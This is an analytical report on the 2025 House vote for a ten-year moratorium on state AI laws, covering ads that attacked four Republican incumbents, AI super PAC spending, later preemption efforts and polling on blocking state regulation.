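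Four people supplied almost all the money the super PACs reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on campaign finance records. The tracker's total of $80.8 million appears to count twice a $5 million transfer between two of the super PACs, so outside donors probably gave about $76 million.

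The network itself gave a much higher figure, saying by April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The extra $64 million or so probably includes money for Build American AI and may include pledges.

The super PACs spent $37.6 million in 50 races during the 2026 cycle. Half of this supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went into the campaign against Alex Bores in New York, and the super PACs spent nothing against any Republican. None of the four House members in Tomorrow Together's ads was among the eight candidates the super PACs spent the most on. Sledge found that the super PACs mostly avoided contested seats in the general election, so they probably did little to answer the ads in the four districts.

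It held back even though the main super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Another group, Innovation Council Action, had the backing of White House adviser David Sacks and planned to choose candidates by scoring their support for Trump's AI agenda. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group as sharing Leading the Future's goal of a single national framework.

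### Preemption after July 2025

Cruz told reporters within weeks of the Senate vote that the moratorium would "absolutely" return. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, blamed the moratorium's defeat on vague drafting and efforts to make it fit the rules for budget bills. If so, a more clearly drafted version in another bill might have had a chance.

Republicans tried again that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language, and House leaders considered putting it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters the idea was "controversial." Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks. Opposition in both parties, including from Republican state leaders, kept the provision out of the bill.

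Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he used lawsuits, federal money and the powers of existing agencies. He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most onerous ones.

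States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to some of the money left in a federal broadband program. Trump also told agencies to consider withholding other grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws. Cruz had tried a similar method in the Senate, where his version of the moratorium applied only to states that took money from a new $500 million AI fund.

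The order also called for a draft federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exception, which came seven months after the House vote, was a significant concession. But it limited only what Trump's advisers could recommend to Congress, and the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

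In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for what other people did with their models. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. On the same day, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. She had led Republican opposition to the moratorium in 2025, but now called for "one federal rulebook for AI."

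Her two positions are consistent, because her draft would replace the state laws it overrode with new duties. Developers would owe a duty of care, and individuals could sue them over defective designs. House Democrats responded that day with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect states' power to pass AI laws. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer of Virginia, said states needed this power until federal action ensured that AI was safe, which left room for a national standard later.

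In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most serious attempt at a compromise, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party supported it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties of $1 million per violation.

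The draft bill was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. It would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, but not the state's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. It still drew opposition. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called federal preemption a "non-starter," and the leaders of two unions gave the bill a "hard no." NetChoice, a technology trade group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were divided between compromise and more sweeping regulation, and that one of their leading House members undercut the draft.

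Congress was unlikely to pass any major AI law before the election. By late September the only plausible measure concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

### Prospects under a Democratic Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes their plans for bills on independent testing of advanced AI, companies' liability for harm and the effect of data centers on electricity prices. Trahan intended to pursue both testing and liability. The report mentions no Democratic plan to preempt state laws.

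Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that Trump's power to veto any of these bills favors light regulation, because a stricter bill would not survive a veto. This argument, from the libertarian Cato Institute, underrates Trump's need for Democratic votes to get preemption through Congress. Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for a weak federal standard, so a deal would probably have to resemble the Obernolte-Trahan draft, with real duties for the largest developers in exchange for limits on the states.

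Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. He said a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, or Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thought a federal standard was possible, but expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms. If Congress deadlocks, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes one down or a state gives way to keep its federal money.

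## Whether the vote supports what the ads say

Tomorrow Together's ads presented a vote for the May 2025 budget bill as a vote to block state safety laws. Whether that was accurate depends partly on the moratorium's wording and partly on how much a vote on a very large bill shows about a member's view of one clause.

### The text the House passed

The moratorium was a subsection of Section 43201 of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and took up about two pages of a bill more than a thousand pages long. In the version the U.S. House of Representatives passed, the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred every state, county and city from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The bar would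 have lasted ten years from the day the bill became law.

Under the House version, states could still have passed AI laws but not enforced them. It made no exception for laws already in effect, so the American Innovators Network's assurance that those laws would stand was wrong about that version. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note for businesses, said the bill would preempt existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah.

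The bill's definitions were broad. It borrowed an existing federal definition of AI, which the law firm DLA Piper quotes. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI.

The term "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision, even if it did not use AI. A statistical formula written in the 1980s to rank tenants or job applicants would have qualified.

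The House text let states enforce any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits and zoning.

A law that eased deployment also had to avoid placing substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling, civil liability or taxes, unless the requirements came from federal law or from a generally applicable state law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

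The bill joined these conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them to qualify for the exception. A generally applicable law, such as one against consumer fraud, treats AI like any other product, but its main purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy. Read literally, the exception would not have protected it.

A defender of the bill could answer that a fraud law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. Courts would probably have accepted this, because judges usually presume that Congress does not displace ordinary state law unless it does so clearly. But whenever a state sued a company under a general law over something its software did, the company could have argued that the bill blocked the suit.

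The criminal exception and the reference to interstate commerce were late changes, which House Republicans made before the bill left the House, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* (Washington Examiner) and *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) both quoted the older wording. Their readers could easily have thought, wrongly, that the House had voted to suspend criminal laws on AI as well.

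### From committee to the final law

The bill moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to end debate. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that is not mainly about spending or revenue. The House has no such rule, so its members could include a regulatory clause and leave any challenge to the Senate. Before the committee debate began, Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* said the moratorium was unlikely to survive.

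The table lists the main votes. None of the four incumbents sat on the committee that wrote the clause.

| Date in 2025 | Vote | Result | Votes of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–14 | House committee amendment to remove the moratorium | Failed, 24–29 | None |
| May 14 | House committee approval of the section containing it | Passed, 29–24 | None |
| May 22 | House motion to remove food aid and health provisions | Failed, 212–216 | All no |
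| May 22 | House passage of H.R. 1 with the moratorium | Passed, 215–214 | All yes |
| July 1 | Senate amendment to remove the moratorium | Passed, 99–1 | None |
| July 1 | Senate passage of H.R. 1 without it | Passed, 51–50 | None |
| July 3 | House passage of the Senate version | Passed, 218–214 | All yes |

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the clause. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered the amendment to remove it and called the clause an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech," according to Privacy Daily (2025). Guthrie replied that Congress had to work across party lines on a single national standard. S&P Global reported that Republicans also defeated several other Democratic amendments to the moratorium.

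Axios (2025) reported that the committee approved the communications section, which contained the clause, by 29 to 24. The Markup (2025) gives a different count, 30 to 24, for the committee's vote on the budget bill.

Committee members voted directly on the moratorium through Pallone's amendment, but the full House never did. The resolution setting the terms of the floor debate adopted the final changes to the bill automatically. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, complained in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that the Rules Committee had rejected all 547 Democratic amendments.

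Democrats had one chance to change the bill on the floor, a motion to send it back to committee with instructions. Lori Trahan, who later helped write the compromise draft on federal AI rules, made the motion. It would have removed cuts to food aid, along with the whole health subtitle, including its changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. It would not have changed the moratorium, which was in the communications subtitle, so the four incumbents' votes against the motion are not evidence of their views on AI.

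The House passed the bill just before 7 a.m. on May 22. Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett all voted yes, as did 211 other Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's official summary, *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). The summary has the earlier date because the legislative day ran through the night. Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio were the only Republicans to vote no. Andy Harris of Maryland voted "present," and two Republicans missed the vote. No Democrat voted yes.

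In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee tried to satisfy the Byrd rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. Its June 5 version tied the ban to $500 million in new funding for a broadband program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian who advises the Senate on its rules, found that the new version complied with them, according to Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*. After that ruling, opponents could no longer rely on the rules to defeat the moratorium and needed the votes to remove it.

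Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise was gaining support until Blackburn withdrew and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

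The 99–1 count exaggerates how unpopular the idea was among Republican senators. Some had been ready to accept a weaker moratorium days earlier, and Cruz voted to remove the clause only after his deal had collapsed. So the Senate vote does not show that nearly everyone in their party opposed what the House members had supported.

Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to pass the rest of the bill in the Senate. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, with only two Republicans voting against it, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy. The four incumbents voted for the bill twice, once with the moratorium and once without it. The second vote is no better evidence of their views on AI than the first, because rejecting the Senate's version would have meant giving up the tax cuts too.

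### Six laws under the moratorium

No court interpreted the moratorium, so its effect on any particular law is a matter of judgment. The House wording gives mixed results when applied to six actual laws.

| Law | Means of enforcement | Likely effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Private lawsuits | Probably blocked |
| Wisconsin's labeling rule for AI in political ads (2024) | Civil fines | Probably blocked |
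| Michigan's law on election deepfakes (2023) | Criminal penalties and court orders | Criminal penalties allowed, court orders unclear |
| Pennsylvania's law on AI-made sexual images (2024) | Criminal penalties | Not blocked |
| Arizona's law on health insurance denials (2025) | Insurance regulation | Probably not blocked |
| Marana, Arizona's data center ordinance (2024) | Local zoning | Probably not blocked |

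California's law most closely matches the ads about chatbots and children. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also give regular reminders and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. California enacted the law in October 2025, after the Senate had removed the ten-year moratorium, but the moratorium would have covered new laws as well as existing ones.

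Lawyers could have disagreed about whether the moratorium blocked private lawsuits. The California law lets people harmed by a violation sue, and the moratorium provided only that no "State" could "enforce" such a law. A parent's lawyer could have argued that a private plaintiff is not the state. Sullivan's objection that the House bill lacked a real preemption clause concerns the same gap. Congress usually preempts state law by making it invalid, but this text only forbade enforcement.

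The company's lawyer would answer that a state court enforces the law when it awards damages. The company's reading is the stronger one. The bill listed civil liability among the requirements that could disqualify a law from the exception for laws that ease deployment, which suggests that its drafters expected the ban to cover laws that impose civil liability. New York's law on AI companions, adopted earlier in May 2025, would have raised less doubt because the state's attorney general enforces it.

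The Wisconsin and Michigan laws both deal with deceptive AI in elections, but the moratorium would have affected them differently. Wisconsin requires political ads to label AI-generated audio and video, with a civil fine of up to $1,000 for a violation. Because the penalty is civil, the moratorium's criminal exception would not have applied. The state could argue that its rule regulates advertisers and not AI systems, but the rule is hard to separate from the technology because it applies only to AI content.

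Michigan makes it a crime to distribute certain deceptive AI-made media shortly before an election, and prosecutors could have kept bringing charges if the block had become law. Candidates can also ask a Michigan court to stop the distribution, but they may have lost that option. The bill's phrase "to the extent that" might protect everything in a provision with a criminal penalty, or only the penalty itself.

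Wisconsin's labeling rule came up in Van Orden's campaign. Jodi Emerson, a Democratic state legislator who had co-sponsored the rule, called the AI-made videos he had posted on social media "repulsive" but said the rule did not cover them, according to Up North News' *Van Orden’s deepfake videos don’t violate state law*. Under the moratorium, Wisconsin probably could not have enforced the rule against anyone.

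Pennsylvania's law is the simplest case because it criminalizes creating or distributing AI-generated sexual images of children, and the House text allowed states to enforce criminal provisions.

Arizona's law requires an insurer's medical director to review a denial of care personally, using independent judgment, instead of relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Its Republican sponsor promoted it as protection against denials by AI. But the rule applies equally to a recommendation from a person, so the state could have argued that it regulates insurers rather than AI. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, would also have helped Arizona. It generally prevents a federal statute from overriding state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically concerns insurance, and the moratorium did not mention insurance.

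Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, adopted rules in late 2024 that kept data centers from using the town's drinking water for cooling. Two phrases in the bill could have worried towns with rules like these. The bill's definition of an AI system included "hardware," and data center servers are hardware that runs AI. Its exception for easing deployment also mentioned zoning, and there would have been no need to mention it if the ban could never have applied to zoning laws. Both phrases appear in the plain-text copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

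Still, a limit on a building's water supply does not regulate the software or chips inside it. Courts are also reluctant to conclude that Congress has taken over local land use unless Congress has clearly said so. A town's rule would have been more likely to be blocked if it restricted buildings because they ran AI than if it limited water or noise.

The moratorium might therefore have affected existing law less in these four states than in California or Colorado. It would have had more effect on the laws their legislatures could pass next. A state could still have regulated AI with criminal penalties, but most consumer protection relies on fines, lawsuits and orders to change a product, which suit a company that makes a mistake better than prosecution does.

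### The claims about children, jobs, data centers and catastrophe

No one appears to have independently fact-checked the Tomorrow Together ads. Their central charge, that the four incumbents voted to block state AI safety laws, is accurate if it means they voted for a bill that would have done so. The charge leaves out that the bill covered hundreds of other matters and that the AI clause never became law.

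An ad saying the incumbents voted to block state AI laws would be true, but one saying they blocked those laws would be false, because the May 2025 vote did not take away any state's power to enforce them. Raw Story describes the ads as going after the incumbents "for blocking" state-level safety laws, while Curi describes a vote they cast "to block" state regulations.

The bill's text supports the ads about children well. The House version had no exception for child safety, and later Republican proposals included one. Laws against possessing or distributing abusive images would have survived because they are criminal laws. But a chatbot cannot be prosecuted for manipulating a teenager, and most rules that make a company design it differently are civil, so the moratorium would have suspended them.

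"Groom" is a loaded word for what a chatbot does, since it normally describes an adult gaining a child's trust in order to abuse the child. The ads used it to describe a danger to children, and their claim about the vote does not depend on it. But a viewer could wrongly conclude that the incumbents had voted to protect people who prey on children, when the measure made an exception for criminal laws.

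The vote's link to job losses is much weaker and largely indirect. State and local laws on AI at work mostly concerned fairness in hiring and promotion, such as New York City's requirement that employers audit hiring software for bias. Hardly any limited an employer's freedom to replace workers with AI. The moratorium would have suspended many of the fairness rules and might have stopped states from taxing AI to help people who lost their jobs.

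The data center ads are weak because the moratorium was aimed at rules on AI itself, while the main local complaints about data centers concerned electricity, water, noise and land. Marana's ordinance would probably have survived for the same reason, and state regulators could most likely have kept setting higher electricity rates for data centers. An ad that used data centers to suggest a member's general sympathy for the industry would be expressing an opinion, but the moratorium's text doesn't support a claim that the vote took away a town's power to refuse a data center.

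The vote is more closely connected to the ads' "end of the world" charge than to their claims about jobs or data centers, even though that charge sounds the least plausible. Some state legislators wanted developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic accidents and report dangerous incidents. The moratorium would have blocked a law like the one Illinois legislators passed in 2026, because it relies on civil enforcement. It is therefore fair to describe the vote as one against state safeguards. But nobody knows how much such laws reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so any suggestion in the ads that the vote made disaster likely is speculative.

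### The charge of "lining their pockets"

It is unclear whose pockets the slogan "Lining their pockets, emptying yours" refers to. If "their" means the AI companies, the moratorium gives the slogan some support, because companies would have saved money by ignoring state rules. The budget bill's tax breaks support it better. They let businesses deduct research costs and equipment purchases from taxable income immediately, which is valuable to companies that buy large numbers of AI chips. Unlike the moratorium, the tax breaks became law.

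The second half of the slogan also fits the whole bill better than the AI clause. Democrats spent most of the House debate on cuts to Medicaid and food aid. Danny Davis of Illinois told the House that 13.7 million people would lose health care. Suspending state AI laws would not have emptied many pockets on its own, though it might have cost some consumers money by leaving them exposed to fraud.

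If "their" refers to the four incumbents, the slogan implies that the industry paid them. Neither Raw Story nor Curi mentions an industry donation to any of the four, and it is unclear how much their campaigns received from AI companies' political committees, executives or employees. Federal law bars candidates from spending campaign contributions on personal expenses, so a large donation would have helped them win but not literally lined their pockets.

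Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, did not exist until August 2025, three months after the vote, so its money cannot explain the vote. The network had received $125 million from its main backers by November 2026, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), but the four Republicans were not among its biggest beneficiaries. The industry could have helped them in other ways before or after the vote, but any suggestion of this in the ads needs evidence.

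FEC records can show donations from technology companies' employees, because campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle. A donation from a large technology company's political committee would not prove much on its own, because these committees give to many incumbents in both parties. They can contribute up to $5,000 to a candidate for each election. A rise in donations around May 2025 would be better evidence, as would much larger totals for the four Republicans than for Democrats in similar seats.

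### Whether members answer for every part of a bill

The narrow margin is the best argument for holding the four responsible. The House passed H.R. 1 by one vote, so any one of them could have stopped that version by voting no. Other Republicans used this leverage. Members from New York and other high-tax states won a larger deduction for state and local taxes, and conservatives won an earlier start for Medicaid work requirements. Speaker Mike Johnson told the House shortly before the vote that "every single Member had a say in this."

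A single Republican had somewhat less power to block the bill than one might infer from the vote count. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican who missed the vote, said he would have voted yes, and party leaders could have delayed the vote to find more support. But leaders would have found it hard to ignore four members from swing districts acting together, and removing the AI clause would have been a smaller concession than those the party made on taxes.

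A rule that members answer only for clauses that receive a separate vote would also be easy to abuse. Leaders could put an unpopular measure in a popular bill, refuse all amendments and then say their members weren't responsible for the measure. Congress passes much of its most important legislation in large packages, so voters who accepted that excuse would have trouble holding anyone responsible for that legislation.

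The vote cannot show what the four Republicans thought of the moratorium, because H.R. 1 also extended the 2017 tax cuts, funded border enforcement and reduced spending on health and food programs. A Republican who disliked the AI clause but wanted the tax cuts would have voted the same way as one who wanted both.

The reasoning behind the ads would also justify attacks that Democrats would consider unfair. All 212 Democrats who voted opposed the bill, which also cut taxes on tips, an idea the Senate had approved without objection two days earlier. An ad could say they voted against tax relief for waiters, and it would be accurate in the same limited way. Most would reply that they opposed the rest of the bill, and the four Republicans could give the same kind of answer about AI.

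Not knowing about the moratorium is a weaker defense. Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known about it when she voted, but committee members had argued over it in public more than a week earlier. The Markup reported on May 16 that it would stop AI legislation around the country. It is unclear whether any of the four knew about the clause, objected to it beforehand or regretted it later. Members cannot read every page of such a bill in a few days, but they have staff to warn them about provisions that would override their own states' laws.

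A member could also have expected the Senate to remove the clause under the Byrd rule. That would have been a reasonable prediction in May but a weak excuse for voting yes. The parliamentarian later approved Cruz's version, which showed that members could not have safely relied on that prediction.

The arguments for responsibility justify an ad about what the four did, but not one about why they did it. "He voted for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI safety laws" is accurate for each of them, while "He sold out to the AI industry" would require evidence about donations, lobbying or his own statements. An incumbent who disliked the moratorium could have weakened even the accurate claim by saying so after the vote, as Greene did, or by opposing the attempt to revive it in November 2025.

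## Whether voters oppose blocking state AI laws

Polls from 2025 and 2026 support Tomorrow Together's belief that blocking state AI laws was unpopular. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and even among Trump voters, more people opposed the idea than supported it. The polls are much weaker evidence that the issue would decide many people's votes for Congress.

### The Workbench Strategy polls

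The group's own evidence came from the Workbench Strategy surveys, which found that voters were more concerned about efforts to block state AI regulation than about data center controversies. Democrats led by seven to ten points on holding AI executives accountable. The surveys also found broad support for making data centers cover utility costs and for holding AI companies liable for harm. Curi also reported that majorities in all four districts said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote.

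Curi gives no sample sizes, interview dates or question wording, and it is unclear whether Tomorrow Together ever published them. Some other poll sponsors disclosed more. For its polls against the Obernolte-Trahan bill, Tech Oversight (2026) said it surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California district on May 14 and 15, and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district on May 19 and 20. It gave margins of error of 3.3 and 3.9 points and linked to the results.

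The margin of error on the seven-to-ten-point lead depends on the sample size. It is larger than the margin on either party's share, because a poll that overstates one party usually understates the other. With 400 interviews, a common number for a single House district, the margin of error on a seven-point lead would be eight or nine points. One such result could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain four in the same direction that way.

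A sponsor's poll can still be honest and useful. Tomorrow Together was about to pay for these ads, so it had good reason to want to know which message worked best. But a sponsor also chooses the questions, their order and the results that reporters see. Curi reported no findings on how voters ranked AI against the cost of living or health care, and Workbench may not have asked.

The comparison with data centers depends heavily on question wording that is not public. "Efforts to block state AI regulation" describes politicians taking something away, while "data center controversies" is vague and could include complaints a respondent considers exaggerated. If Workbench used phrases like these, they may explain part of the difference.

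The Democratic lead is also hard to interpret without knowing how the parties stood overall in the same surveys. A seven-point lead on AI executives would be a real advantage in a district where the race was tied, but it would add almost nothing if Democrats were already ahead by six points.

Ganapathy's claim that Republicans were on the wrong side of an "80-20 issue" does not appear to rest on a published poll question about state AI laws. Raw Story quotes the remark without citing one. The nearest match is a *Fox News Poll* question about the pace of AI development, on which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). A voter who favors caution could still want the federal government, rather than the states, to impose it.

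### National polls on blocking state laws

The first polls on the moratorium on state AI laws came out within weeks of the House vote. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, commissioned one from the firm Echelon Insights. Fifty-nine percent of voters opposed the moratorium, and Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025). When Echelon presented a one-sided statement against the moratorium, 81 percent agreed with it. That is close to Ganapathy's figure, but the direct question is the better guide to opinion.

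The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that also opposed the moratorium, got a similar result in a poll with YouGov. Of 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55 percent opposed the moratorium and 18 percent supported it, according to the institute's own account, which Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.

Opinion had barely changed by November, when Republicans considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* from that month, 57 percent opposed the idea, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the split was 75 to 25, so "80-20" was a modest exaggeration. Trump voters opposed the provision by 43 to 25 percent, with 32 percent unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70 to 14.

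The sponsors of these polls had taken a side. Common Sense Media used its results to lobby the Senate, and in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, its chief executive, James Steyer, listed them as one of three reasons to remove the moratorium. The institute's November question also described preemption as an addition to "a military spending bill," and some respondents may have objected more to adding it to that bill than to the policy itself.

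Still, most respondents opposed blocking state AI laws even when the question included the main argument for doing so. In January 2026, soon after Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws, Tech Oversight (2026) asked about 1,800 people whether states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, or should not, so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations. Respondents favored letting states pass laws by 57 to 24 percent. But the question began by mentioning Trump's order, which probably pushed some Democrats toward the first answer and some Republicans toward the second.

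Pollsters with no stake in the dispute more often asked who should be in charge, and their results were more favorable to the federal government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. In May, a Fox News poll found that 51 percent of registered voters gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 39 percent for state governments.

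These answers do not show support for the moratorium. In the same Annenberg survey, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 percent said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53 percent said it had done too little. Most people who wanted the federal government to lead wanted it to do more, while the House bill would have stopped states from regulating AI and added no federal rules.

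### Two questions with opposite results

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, got a very different answer than the Institute for Family Studies did in the same month. The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) and asked whether they preferred one national AI policy or fifty state ones. They chose the national policy by 71 to 29 percent. The table compares the two questions with the more neutral Annenberg wording and the Tech Oversight question, which gave a reason for each side.

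| Sponsor | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Tech Oversight | States able to pass AI laws to meet local needs, or prohibited to avoid a patchwork | 57% able, 24% prohibited, 18% not sure |
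| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Federal or state governments to take the lead on regulating AI | 52% federal |

The institute told respondents what states would lose but didn't mention anything they would get in return. TechNet mentioned a national policy but not that states would have to give up their own laws, and its phrase "50 individual states mandating" sounds like a nuisance even before respondents think about AI. TechNet also gave no "not sure" option on this question, so unsure respondents had to pick a side. About a quarter of the institute's respondents were unsure.

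Both majorities can be real, because a voter could reasonably want Congress to regulate AI and want states to be free to act until it does. If the same people had answered both questions and the results had been the same, at least 28 percent of them would have opposed blocking the states and also preferred a single national policy. The Common Sense Media poll also supports this reading, since 73 percent wanted both the federal and state governments to regulate.

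TechNet's survey repeated its question about a national policy after presenting respondents with a case for one. In between, each respondent answered about a dozen other questions, nearly all of which gave reasons for a single standard, such as competition with China or the burden on startups. Only one included an argument for letting states lead. Support for the national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent, and TechNet put the higher figure at the top of its summary.

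The summary also changed the meaning of one result by omitting the word "national." It reported that 68 percent of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. Morning Consult had asked about "national security standards," which few people would expect local authorities to set.

Opponents of preemption wrote slanted questions too. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked likely voters about putting preemption in the defense bill and gave each party's argument. Its version of the Democrats' argument called such provisions "unrelated and unpopular," so respondents were told the policy was unpopular before they gave their own view.

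The House provision voted on in May 2025 had no national standard, so a question about blocking states is the fairer test of opinion on that vote. YouGov (2025) put it plainly, asking 14,928 adults whether they supported "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI." TechNet's wording is closer to what Trump asked for in November 2025. Neither wording describes a compromise like the Obernolte-Trahan draft well.

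Many people who disliked the moratorium would therefore have agreed with an incumbent who answered the ads by calling for one strong national standard. Few would have known that his vote was inconsistent with that position unless his Democratic opponent had the time and money to tell them.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

Nationally, neither party had a clear advantage on AI five weeks before the election. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 24 to 28 survey of 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21 percent the Republican Party, a difference well within the 2.9-point margin of error. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

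Curi described this result as showing that Americans were "unsure" which party to trust, but distrust is a better description. Someone who says that neither party can be trusted has reached a judgment that a Democratic ad has to overcome, while someone who is unsure may not have thought about the question. In an earlier survey of 1,000 registered voters for NBC News, which ended on March 3, most also did not trust either party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

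Curi also treated the Workbench surveys as a sign that opinion had shifted toward Democrats. That is possible, given how much attention AI received in the fall, but the NORC and Workbench figures are not enough to show it. NORC asked a national sample of adults who would do better at handling AI. Workbench asked voters in four swing districts who would hold AI executives accountable, which is a natural strength for a party that criticizes large corporations. NORC also let respondents say they trusted neither party, and it is unclear whether Workbench did. Any one of these differences could produce a gap of several points.

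Trump's own ratings were much worse than his party's. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI and 67 percent disapproved (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This gave Democrats an opportunity that the question about parties does not measure, because an ad could tie a Republican incumbent to the president instead of asking viewers to trust Democrats.

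Voters' views on who should regulate AI also seem to depend on what they think of those in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Some of Democrats' enthusiasm for state laws may come from opposition to Trump and could fade under a Democratic president.

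### Why a lopsided opinion can move few votes

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when they choose a candidate, regardless of which side they take. For example, large majorities have supported background checks on all gun buyers for years, but Congress has not required them, partly because opponents of new gun laws are more likely to base their vote on the issue. Blocking state AI laws also has a minority of intense supporters, but they are mainly companies and investors, who have more influence through money than through votes.

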